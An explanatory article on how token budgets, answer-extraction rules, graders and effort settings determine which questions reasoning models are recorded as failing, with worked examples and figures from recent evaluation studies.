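# How the evaluation setup decides which questions a reasoning model is counted as failing

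## What "not solved correctly" means

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), before it answers. Evaluators usually test such models on questions with known answers and record each question as solved or not solved. People add these records up into benchmark scores, use them to decide which questions should go to a stronger model, and train software on them to predict failures. Whether a question is recorded as "not solved correctly" depends on both the model and the test procedure, because a right answer can get lost at several steps of the procedure.

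### One question through the pipeline

*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of an attempt by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, at a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. In the problem, a number is "*b*-eautiful" if it has two digits in base *b* and those digits add up to its square root. The task is to find the smallest base with more than ten such numbers. The answer is 211, because a base *b* has 2^*k* − 1 of them, where *k* is the number of different primes that divide *b* − 1, and 210 is the smallest number with four different prime factors.

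The evaluator puts the question in a prompt, which may add instructions such as "put the final answer in a box". The evaluator also fixes the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. The model then generates its reasoning text, called a trace. QwQ-32B's trace gets as far as base 121, which has seven such numbers. From then on the model repeats the same few sentences, proposing 121, rejecting it because seven solutions are too few, and proposing it again.

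Generation ends when the model finishes or reaches the token budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed in one attempt. The budget usually covers both reasoning and answer. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, reasoning and answer share 32,768 tokens, with none reserved for the answer, so a model that uses them all on reasoning gives no answer.

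Next, a rule or another model extracts the final answer from the text. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) uses a line beginning "ANSWER:" and, if there is none, can fall back on the last number in the response. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) is stricter. It counts only the first boxed answer after the reasoning, and marks a response without a readable box incorrect even if the right value appears elsewhere in plain text. If the budget ran out in the middle of QwQ-32B's loop, the strict rule would find no answer, while the last-number rule would return 121 or, if the cutoff came a few words earlier, 7.

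Finally, the grader compares the extracted answer with the reference answer, 211, and writes the label. A missing answer, 7 and 121 all fail to match, so they get the same failure label. Under the strict rule, a finished response that gave 211 in plain text would also get that label.

### The label as a function

In symbols, the failure label is

*y*(question, model, setup, random draw) = 0 if the grader finds a match, and 1 otherwise.

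The setup is everything the evaluator fixes besides the model and the questions: prompt, token budget, sampling settings, answer extraction, grader and reference answers. The random draw is any randomness in the model's generation. Most of the trouble comes from putting every response that doesn't match the reference answer in the same category. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states openly that a response counts as incorrect if extraction finds no answer.

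Each of the four arguments is easy to drop in conversation, and each omission changes the claim.

Unless "not solved correctly" refers to a particular question, it describes only an average, and the same average can come from failures that cluster on certain questions or from failures scattered across attempts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent across attempts at the same question and varied more between questions.

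If the claim doesn't name the model, it becomes "this is a hard question", which leaves out whom the question is hard for. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned to questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the estimated difficulty of those questions for 22 models. Even a model's name may not be specific enough. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

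When people say a model failed a question, the evaluation setup is the detail they most readily leave out. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tabulated the conditions behind published AIME 2024 scores for open reasoning models and found no clear standard for software or sampling settings. One model, Oat-Zero-7B, had a sequence length of 3,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the 32,768 in the legal comparison. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The setup can change the result even for a single response. Jo and colleagues applied five extraction rules to one answer by Qwen3-32B to a multiple-choice question. One rule found nothing, another found the model's actual choice, and a third returned "C", a unit of measurement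 in the text of the option.

Ignoring random sampling means treating the result of one attempt as a fixed trait of the model. When *Nudgeability* (2026) repeated its tests with three random seeds, it had to relabel which questions each model was competent on for every seed, using the answers sampled under that seed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove sampling randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests.

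### What a bare "wrong" can stand for

At least four different events produce a failure label.

An **unfinished answer** is an attempt that reaches the token limit before giving a final answer. Researchers disagree about whether it should count as "not solved correctly". *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument, treats finishing within its 65,536-token limit as part of solving an item. That is fair if the eventual user also faces a limit, but running out of tokens is still different from giving a wrong answer. Jo and colleagues used a limit of 4,096 tokens and found that 2.8% to 6.8% of responses, depending on the model, broke off mid-reasoning, mostly after the text had begun to repeat itself. They applied each model's best answer-extraction rule to these fragments. For Qwen3-32B, 37.1% of the fragments yielded the correct option, 32.2% a wrong one and 30.7% nothing valid.

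The second event is a finished response with **no answer extracted**. The model may have ignored the format or refused to answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) verifies responses in two rounds to catch formatting errors. A response with only a formatting error is incorrect in round one, but can become correct in round two if it contains the right answer. Refusals and responses over the token limit stay incorrect in both rounds.

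An **equivalent answer rejected** is a correct answer that the extraction rule finds but the grader fails to recognise, such as 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. How often this happens is hard to establish. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, at first recorded 168 of 3,042 model–question pairs as reasoning failures. Exact matching could not tell a differently worded right answer from a wrong one, so *AusClinBench* added explicit lists of options to nine questions and ran every model on them again. Reasoning failures on those nine questions fell from 107 pairs to 16. Some of that drop must come from the lists making the questions easier, since recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and the data cannot separate this effect from that of more accurate grading.

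The remaining case is a true **wrong answer**, where the model finished, the rule extracted its answer, and the answer actually differs from a correct reference. This is what most people take "wrong" to mean.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports one lost request, with no recorded answer or token count, so nobody could tell whether the model had failed. Evaluators should rerun lost requests or report them separately.

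In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives a model 1,000 questions under setup A, which has a 4,000-token limit, strict answer extraction and exact-match grading.

| Outcome under setup A (invented figures) | Questions | Recorded as |
|---|---:|---|
| Marked correct | 620 | Solved |
| Unfinished answer | 150 | Failure |
| Finished, no answer extracted | 60 | Failure |
| Equivalent answer rejected | 40 | Failure |
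| Wrong answer | 130 | Failure |

The score is 62%, with 380 failure labels. Only 130 of those, about a third, are for wrong answers. The 40 rejected equivalents are false failures, meaning the answer was right but the attempt was labeled a failure. The 60 responses without an extracted answer may include more false failures, and someone would have to read them to find out. The 150 unfinished responses have no final answer, and only another run can show what the model would have answered with more tokens.

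Wrong attempts can also be marked correct. In setup A, these would be among the 620, which few people check. On multiple-choice questions, a guess or a stray "C" can match the reference. Graders can accept wrong answers too. Jo and colleagues had several models grade the same Qwen3-32B answers to trivia questions. Qwen3-14B accepted 49.5% of them, while a smaller model, R1-Llama-8B, accepted 93.9%. A comparison with human judgements on a sample of 100 outputs showed that R1-Llama-8B was biased toward "correct". A wrong attempt can also pass if the code treats missing text as approval. In an early run of *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a provider's rate limit cut off one reviewing model on 29% of problems, and the software counted the resulting empty reviews as approvals.

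Some evaluators already use more than two labels. The grading prompt in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) includes "not attempted" as well as "correct" and "incorrect", for responses that omit the important information without contradicting the reference. This third label helps, but it would still not show whether the budget or the model caused the failure.

### Three claims people make from one label

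Suppose the label is a failure, and an honest one. People go on to say any of the following:

- *This attempt failed.* The label supports this directly, for one draw under one setup.
- *The model usually fails this question.* This is a claim about the success rate, the probability that a fresh attempt under the same setup is marked correct, and one attempt is thin evidence for it. A model that solves a question 70% of the time will still fail it on three single attempts in ten.
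- *The model cannot solve this question.* This claim ranges over setups as well as draws. It requires that no reasonable prompt, budget or answer format would produce a solution.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain complexity. It concluded that the models still failed to develop generalisable problem-solving capabilities. In reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the scoring could not separate failures of reasoning from limits on output. Some instances of the River Crossing puzzle also had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the scorer recorded a failure each time.

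Lawsen was right about River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable instances, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, fits Lawsen's explanation less well. A full solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. At his estimate of ten tokens a move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, far below the 64,000-token limit he considers, yet models began to fail at around eight disks. Lawsen noticed this gap and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes most of the pressure on length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble at about eight disks. They ran ten trials per size on one model,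 so their results are weak evidence for the exact threshold. Still, output length does not seem to explain all of the failures.

Even then, "cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi" would be too strong a claim. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. Whether the program counts as a solution depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

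Someone reading benchmark results mostly needs the rate at which attempts fail, averaged over questions, and a description of the setup. A few mislabelled questions matter less to them than a setup that penalises one model's habits more than another's, for example when one model boxes its answers and another writes them out.

Someone who routes questions between models needs to know which questions the cheaper model *usually* fails in actual use. In the invented example, the 150 unfinished answers are real failures for this person if the deployed system also stops at 4,000 tokens. The 40 equivalent answers that were rejected are not real failures, because a customer who reads "0.5" has the right answer, and sending the question to a more expensive model would waste money.

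Claims about a monitor, a predictor trained on failure labels, have to match the input it receives. A monitor that reads only the question, before any reasoning begins, can't predict the outcome of random sampling, so at best it can learn how often the model fails that question. A monitor that reads the reasoning trace can try to predict whether that particular attempt will fail. Neither learns from these labels that a question is beyond the model's ability, so Zhang and colleagues define their "operational capability boundary" only for a fixed evaluation setup.

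The claim that a model *cannot* do something matters most to evaluators who want to rule out an ability, such as a dangerous one. They have to make a serious effort to vary the setup, because a weak prompt or a tight budget makes the model look less capable than it is.

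## Choosing the token budget and counting unfinished answers

The token budget is a good setting to vary first, because it is a single number and can have a huge effect on the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, changing only the maximum number of tokens per response. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

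### How a shared limit produces failures

A reasoning model writes its answer last, so when reasoning and answer share a limit, the answer is the first thing to go. If the limit is *B* tokens, an attempt finishes only when

reasoning tokens + answer tokens ≤ *B*.

Under a 4,000-token limit, a model that reasons for 3,900 tokens and needs 200 to write up its answer can be marked wrong even if it worked out the right answer 1,000 tokens earlier. Verma reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode on and a 256-token limit, hit the limit on every attempt before it could write an answer. It scored 8.4%, and even those correct marks are suspect, because the extraction rule had no answer text to read and can only have found matching numbers in the reasoning.

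A useful warning sign is the truncation rate, the share of attempts that hit the limit. In Verma's main sweep, apparently with thinking mode off, accuracy rose as truncation fell:

| Token limit | Attempts that hit the limit | Marked correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of attempts ended before the limit, but the scorer marked 51.55% correct. So for at least a tenth of the questions, the response hit the limit and was still marked correct. Some of those responses had probably already given their answer and kept writing, as Verma noticed in another set of outputs. An evaluator who treats every response at the limit as unfinished would wrongly count these as failures.

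Token limits that suit ordinary models can leave reasoning models with few readable answers. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tests whether models' decisions about the environment hold up under pressure. Its questions have no reference answer, but scoring still requires a readable choice, and the quickest version of the test allows the model 16 tokens to give one. Short limits of this kind left roughly 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unparseable. Northen and Wang first tried a fallback that forced a choice by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, but it produced usable results for only 1% to 31% of items on the worst-affected models. They then let the models finish reasoning and asked for the choice in a separate, structured request, which raised the usable share to between 96% and 100% on every affected model.

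### Finding the limit above which accuracy stops changing

Verma recommends setting aside a sample of questions and running it at a range of token limits, recording accuracy, truncation, response lengths and why each response stopped. The evaluator then picks the smallest limit with acceptably little truncation and accuracy within a chosen tolerance of the plateau, the level where accuracy stops rising, and confirms the choice on a second sample. The evaluator has to repeat this process for each new model, task, prompt or reasoning mode.

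Two comparisons with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K show the effect of raising the token limit below and above that point. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and harmed none. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 changed the final answer on only 7 of 1,319 items (99.47% agreement). One of those seven went from right to wrong, and none went from wrong to right. That single loss is within the noise, because Verma tested both the 512 and 1,024 limits in two separate experiments, and at each limit the two scores differ by the equivalent of one question.

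Anyone producing failure labels should compare results question by question, as Verma did, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens lengthened the average response only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, since most responses ended on their own. Verma didn't measure the longest responses, where the higher limit would add the most tokens. A model stuck in a loop, like QwQ-32B on the AIME problem, will use all the tokens the limit allows.

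Models need far more than 1,024 tokens for harder questions. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, medicine and other subjects. When they cut off the reasoning and made the models answer, average accuracy was 70.1% at 1,000 tokens, 75.0% at 4,000 and 76.8% at 16,000, compared with 76.9% for full runs.

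Models also plateau at different token budgets on the same questions. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) found in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models levelled off by 2,048 tokens of reasoning, while Qwen3 models were still improving. At 8,192 tokens, 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's attempts at GPQA Diamond were unfinished, against 9.1% for gpt-oss-20b. An evaluation that used a limit chosen for gpt-oss would therefore count extra failures against Qwen3-14B because it writes more.

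### Four ways to count an unfinished answer

Even at a sensible token limit, some attempts won't finish. The evaluator can count them as wrong, leave them out, force an answer from the partial trace, or give the model more tokens. The choice matters a lot when the limit is tight. Carlon and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, and examined its attempts after 512 tokens of reasoning.

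| Treatment | What the score measures | Score at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---:|
| Count as wrong | How often the model finishes in time with the right answer | 18.2% |
| Exclude | Accuracy on the attempts that finish in time | Not reported |
| Force an answer | How often the answer available at the limit is right | 59.7% |
| Give more room | Accuracy when the limit no longer matters | 76.8% |

The last figure comes from a separate set of runs that continued past 512 tokens to their natural end.

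Counting unfinished answers as wrong makes sense when the evaluator's users face the same token limit. The choice hardly matters when the limit is generous. Wang and colleagues counted a run as incorrect if the model never produced a valid answer of its own, but this applied to only 68 of 15,377 runs.

Excluding unfinished answers raises the score even though the model solves no more questions. In the invented setup A, leaving out the 150 unfinished answers lifts the score from 62% to 73%. The remaining attempts aren't a fair sample either, because a question's difficulty affects how long the model reasons. Two models will also fail to finish different questions, so their scores will cover different sets of questions. Carlon and colleagues saw a similar selection effect among the attempts still running at each limit. While overall accuracy improved, accuracy on those attempts stayed flat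 or moved up and down because the set of questions kept changing.

Accuracy that leaves out some responses can still be informative if the evaluator also reports how many were left out. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studies models that stop writing out their reasoning after further training on plain questions and answers. It reports accuracy on responses with a complete, non-empty trace, and the share of responses that have one. In several settings, that accuracy stayed high while the share fell sharply, so a reader who saw only the accuracy would have missed the problem. The paper omits the accuracy figure when ten or fewer complete traces remain.

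To force an answer, the evaluator adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning to the partial reasoning and asks for an answer. Part of the score comes from that partial reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B's partial reasoning with reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points. But the model got 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right with no reasoning, so a correct forced answer doesn't show that the partial reasoning had solved the question.

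The score also depends on which model gives the forced answer. Wang and colleagues cut 6,500 attempts at 1,500 tokens. When the original models had to answer from these partial traces, they were right 56.4% of the time. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given options without writing any text, was right 64.8% of the time from the same traces. Jev does well partly because it can answer many of the questions without a trace. Given only the questions, it scored 68.0% across the five benchmarks, while the reasoning models scored 53.4% when they had to answer immediately. If Jev supplies the answer, a correct mark reflects both models and can't serve as a label for the reasoning model alone.

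Some models keep reasoning after the forced stop. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the end-of-reasoning marker partway through traces from four models, using two methods for choosing the stopping point. They counted how often the model later wrote a second marker, a sign that it had gone back to reasoning in the space meant for the answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's attempts with one method and 23% with the other. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 1.3% and 2.8%. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 never wrote a second marker when it had ended its reasoning on its own, and wrote one most often when the forced stop had removed most of the reasoning.

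The extra reasoning can be long. With one of the stopping methods, the R1-distilled model's affected attempts at AIME problems ran for a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it. The extra reasoning also seems to improve accuracy. When Koh and colleagues made the model pay more attention to the inserted marker, most of the resumed reasoning disappeared, and accuracy on the 99 affected attempts at MATH-500, a set of competition problems, dropped from 91.9% to 79.8%. A score reported for 1,000 tokens of reasoning may therefore depend on several thousand.

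An evaluator can deal with this by counting and limiting the tokens after the forced stop. On multiple-choice questions, they can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters immediately after the marker, so the model cannot resume reasoning. Carlon and colleagues used this method for their main results.

Giving the model more tokens is the most direct way to find out what an unfinished attempt would have produced. Continuing the saved trace changes only the token limit, whereas a fresh run also samples a new attempt, so a new success might be due to luck. Rerunning only the unfinished questions also gives them a second chance that questions with finished wrong answers didn't get.

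### Running out of tokens or stopping without an answer

A response can lack an answer because it hit the token limit or because the model ended it without giving one. A larger token budget helps only in the first case. The software that runs the model normally reports why generation stopped, and Verma lists this reason among the things to record for every run.

Without it, the two cases are easy to confuse. Twist and colleagues use one category, "truncated", for responses that reach the limit and responses that end before the reasoning is closed. That category is enough for studying whether complete reasoning survives further training, but too coarse for choosing a budget.

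In a later survey with an 800-token budget, Northen and Wang got a readable choice from three recent open models on only 45%, 35% and 25% of items. The run had no API errors, and they concluded that the models were failing to commit to a choice. The lack of errors rules out lost requests but not unfinished answers, because reaching a token limit isn't an error. Tight limits had already prevented two reasoning models from answering elsewhere in the same work. Deciding between the two explanations would require the stopping reasons. Northen and Wang were right to withhold the three models' scores.

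A looping model runs out of tokens, but a larger budget may never help it. Most of the unfinished responses that Jo and colleagues found had already begun to repeat themselves. A quick check for repeated text in the unfinished traces gives an idea of how many could be completed with a larger budget.

### When more reasoning loses a right answer

If unfinished answers count as wrong, a larger budget can't lower the score on a fixed set of traces. Write *L* for the length at which an attempt finishes and *c* for whether its final answer is right (1 or 0). The attempt's score at limit *B* is

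*c* if *L* ≤ *B*, and 0 otherwise.

Raising *B* can change that score from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Forced answers can show that a model had the right answer halfway through and then abandoned it, but this way of counting can't.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced an answer before the first step of each trace and after every step. They call it "harmful overthinking" when at least one of these answers is right but the final answer is wrong. Most of their tests use models that reason about images, but they also report the effect in text-only models. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, the model VL-Rethinker scored 63.0% with its normal reasoning. Stopping each trace at its first right answer would have given 76.7%, so on 13.7% of the questions the model had a right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. No real system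 could stop this way, because finding the stopping point requires the reference answer.

Some of these lost answers must be lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random five times among four options has a 1 − (3/4)^5, or about 76%, chance of picking the right one at least once. Answers from neighbouring steps of a trace aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), although guessing is much harder without options. This is good evidence that guessing doesn't explain all the lost answers, though the free-form questions may also have been harder.

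A LessWrong post, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, looks for the same pattern in Gemma 4-12b-it, a small Google model, on 1,198 text questions. The model passed through the right answer but ended up wrong on 12.2% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 28.8% of the GPQA Diamond questions, or 14.9% overall. When the author reran the questions where this had happened, it happened again on 46.8% of them. The post suggests that the model may reach a state of "fragile correctness", in which it favours the right answer but further reasoning can lead it away.

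The author accepts that this could simply mean the questions are hard and the model guesses on them. But in about a quarter of the reruns, the model lost a right answer to which it had given a probability above 0.9, and such high confidence makes a random guess less likely. The experiment covers only one small model.

The post also reproduces a figure from the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.8. It shows the model with a lower pass rate on the software engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro at its "max" thinking level than at the next level down, "x-high". More thinking can therefore come with a lower average pass rate. The figure doesn't show that individual attempts reached a working solution and then dropped it, because the two levels involve different runs.

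A lost answer still counts as a failure for labelling, since the user receives the wrong answer, but it is poor evidence that the model can't solve the question. A tighter token budget doesn't reliably prevent lost answers. Caldarella and colleagues found that common early-stopping methods cut redundant reasoning by up to 50% but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

### Announcing a limit and cutting a stored trace

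An evaluator can save a lot of computing by running each model once with a generous token limit and using the saved traces to work out the results for lower limits, as Wang and colleagues did. These results apply to a system that stops the model without warning. If the prompt mentions the limit, the model may write different text right from the start, and the saved traces can't show what it would write.

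Carlon and colleagues measured the difference by comparing pairs of attempts by Qwen3-14B at the same question, after the same number of reasoning tokens. In each pair, one attempt used a prompt with a token limit and a request to be concise, and the other used an ordinary prompt. The questions were all 198 from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro.

The prompt shortened the model's reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the token limit it stated had little effect. As the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. On that benchmark, 1.9% of attempts stayed within the 512-token limit. Verma also found weak control on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 tokens when asked to think for 256 and 735 when asked to think for 1,024.

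Announcing the limit barely changed accuracy after equal amounts of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between the announced and hidden limits ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, it was +2.0 points at the shortest limit and within a point of zero at the others. So the shorter traces came mostly from the model stopping sooner, and there was little sign that it reached answers faster.

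A different instruction, to reason concisely and give a usable answer early, had a clearer effect. After 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, it raised forced-answer accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5% and the share of attempts that had finished with the right answer from 18.2% to 31.9%. An evaluator who counts unfinished answers as wrong would therefore see a gain of almost 14 points, even though the available answers improved by only about 4. By 2,048 tokens, the gain in forced-answer accuracy had shrunk to 1.0 point and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

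### One effort setting, many budgets

Many providers now offer an effort setting, such as "low" or "high", instead of a limit in tokens. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a single effort option and translates it for each provider. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a page of the software's documentation, shows how much the result of choosing "medium" varies:

| Model or service | What "medium" becomes |
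|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 to 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 | A budget of 10,000 reasoning tokens |
| OpenRouter, for models that need a token budget | Half the response's token limit, with a floor of 1,024 and a ceiling of 128,000 |
| OpenAI models, Claude 4.6 and later, Gemini 3 and later | The provider's own "medium" level |
| DeepSeek | "High" |
| Mistral reasoning models | "High", the only level apart from off |

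OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, sets the reasoning budget for some models as a share of the total token limit. At "medium" effort the share is half, so a limit of 4,000 tokens allows 2,000 for reasoning and a limit of 32,768 allows 16,384. A sweep over total limits therefore also changes the reasoning budget, even though the effort setting stays the same.

Providers choose different default effort levels, so leaving the setting alone doesn't solve the problem. UK AISI lists the default as "medium" for GPT-6 Astra, "high" for Claude Opus 5, "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and "max" for GLM-5.3. An evaluator who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort therefore changes both the model and the effort level. Opus 5.5 also reasons even when the effort is set to "none", and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on easy questions at high effort.

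Raising a model's reasoning effort under a tight token limit can also cause it to be counted as failing questions it would otherwise get right. Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss models finish each question at low or medium effort, then compared the result with a high-effort attempt limited to the amount of reasoning the lower-effort attempt had used. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. At a 512-token cutoff, most of the advantage came from lower-effort attempts finishing sooner. With a high enough limit, high effort could reach higher final accuracy.

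Evaluators often can no longer set the reasoning length directly. Anthropic and Google have deprecated their token-budget controls in favour of effort levels, and Claude models from version 4.7 on don't support a reasoning budget in tokens. Evaluators should therefore record the effort level actually sent to the provider and, where the provider reports it, the number of reasoning tokens each attempt used.

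## Extracting the final answer

Once a model has finished within its token limit, software still has to find the answer in the text. Most evaluators use regular expressions, which are patterns that match text such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Others use a second language model to identify the answer.

### One response, several extracted answers

Suppose a model is given the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" with the options (A) 90 °C, (B) 100 °C, (C) 110 °C and (D) 120 °C. In its trace, the model writes, "In high mountains water boils at about 90 °C, so the answer is A. But the question says sea level." After the trace, it writes, "The correct answer is 100 °C", with "100 °C" in a box. Any reader would mark this response correct.

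| Extraction method | What it returns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Letter after "the answer is", anywhere in the text | A | Failure |
| The same pattern, only in the text after the trace | Nothing | Failure |
| Last capital letter from A to D that stands alone | C, from "°C" | Failure |
| Letter on a required line beginning "Answer:" | Nothing | Failure |
| Contents of the last box | "100 °C" | Solved only if the software accepts option text |
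| A language model that sees the options and the response | B, if it reads correctly | Solved |

Four of these six methods produce a false failure. The example is invented, but extraction failed in similar ways on a Qwen3-32B answer that Jo and colleagues examined. The model had boxed the text of an option, with extra formatting commands around it. A rule meant to match many versions of "the answer is" couldn't match that and returned a letter from inside the trace instead.

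### Why rules miss answers

Extraction can fail when a rule looks for a boxed answer and the response has no box, or when a rule looks for plain text and can't handle the commands that draw the box. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that most extraction failures on the MATH benchmark came from missing boxes rather than from errors in reading the mathematics. On GSM8K, the paper accepted four forms of answer, including the last standalone number, and extraction failed for fewer than 0.1% of responses. But a rule that can fall back on the last number will nearly always return something, so this low rate doesn't show that the extracted numbers were the model's final answers.

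Models also often give the text of an option instead of its letter. Jo and colleagues show responses of "Merton" or "fornix" where the rule required something like "(D)". Software can compare the text with the options, but an exact comparison fails if the model rewords the option.

A model may settle on A, find a mistake and change to B, so most careful extraction rules take the last match. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reads boxes from last to first for this reason, and looks for the last standalone label word if no box contains a valid answer. Taking the last match can still extract the wrong option when a model gives its answer and then explains why the other options are wrong. On questions that ask which option is *not* correct, the rule may also pick up a remark in the trace that some other option is correct.

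These problems affect some models far more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often regular expressions failed to find an answer in the output of open models. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rate was 5.2% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro. For the 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model, the rates were 0.0% and 1.3%. If answers that the regular expressions miss count as wrong, the difference between the two models' MMLU-Pro scores partly reflects how they format their answers.

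### Five rules applied to five models

Jo and colleagues measured the effect on reasoning models. They tested Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters and two 8-billion-parameter models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen3. The main benchmark was MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects, and each response could use up to 4,096 tokens. They compared five rules:

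- **strict-match** looks for a few exact phrases, such as "The answer is".
- **flexible-extract** looks for a letter in parentheses, such as "(C)", near the end of the text.
- **instructed-format** looks for a form that the prompt asks for, such as "answer": "C".
- **answer-is-correct** accepts many more phrases, such as "X is the correct answer".
- **last-extract** takes the last capital letter from A to D that stands alone.

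The choice among three standard-looking extraction rules changed which Qwen3 model came first. From best to worst, the order was 8B, 32B, 14B with strict-match; 8B, 14B, 32B with flexible-extract; and 14B, 32B, 8B with answer-is-correct.

The differences were larger on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. Jo and colleagues adapted the rules and left out last-extract, which has no use there.

| Marked correct on GSM8K (%) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
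|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| strict-match | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| flexible-extract | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| instructed-format | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| answer-is-correct | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |

R1-Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-32B by almost 52 percentage points with flexible-extract but loses by almost 8 with instructed-format. An evaluator would probably notice that strict-match had failed, because 3.3% on school word problems is implausibly low for Qwen3-32B. The 54.8% for R1-Llama-8B is more likely to mislead because it looks like a plausible score for a weaker model. The instructed-format rule also adds an instruction to the prompt, so its scores may reflect a change in how the model reasons as well as a change in extraction.

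### Asking the model for its answer again

Jo and colleagues propose a method called Answer Regeneration, which replaces the search for a pattern with a second request to the model:

1. The model answers the question as usual, producing a trace and a response.
2. The software sends back the original prompt and everything the model wrote, adds "Answer:" at the end, and turns thinking mode off.
3. On a multiple-choice question, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters and takes the most likely one. On an open question, the model writes a short answer, and a simple rule removes any formatting.

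On MMLU, regeneration raised every model's score above the one from its best rule. Qwen3-32B gained 5.0 points (from 82.1% to 87.1%), R1-Llama-8B gained 4.0, R1-Qwen3-8B gained 3.1, and the other two gained 1.2 each. The three Qwen3 models also ranked in order of size, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign that the method is more accurate. That is weak evidence, since it assumes that larger models should score higher. On GSM8K, regeneration gave the best score for four of the five models, but for Qwen3-8B it scored slightly below answer-is-correct (91.1% against 91.9%).

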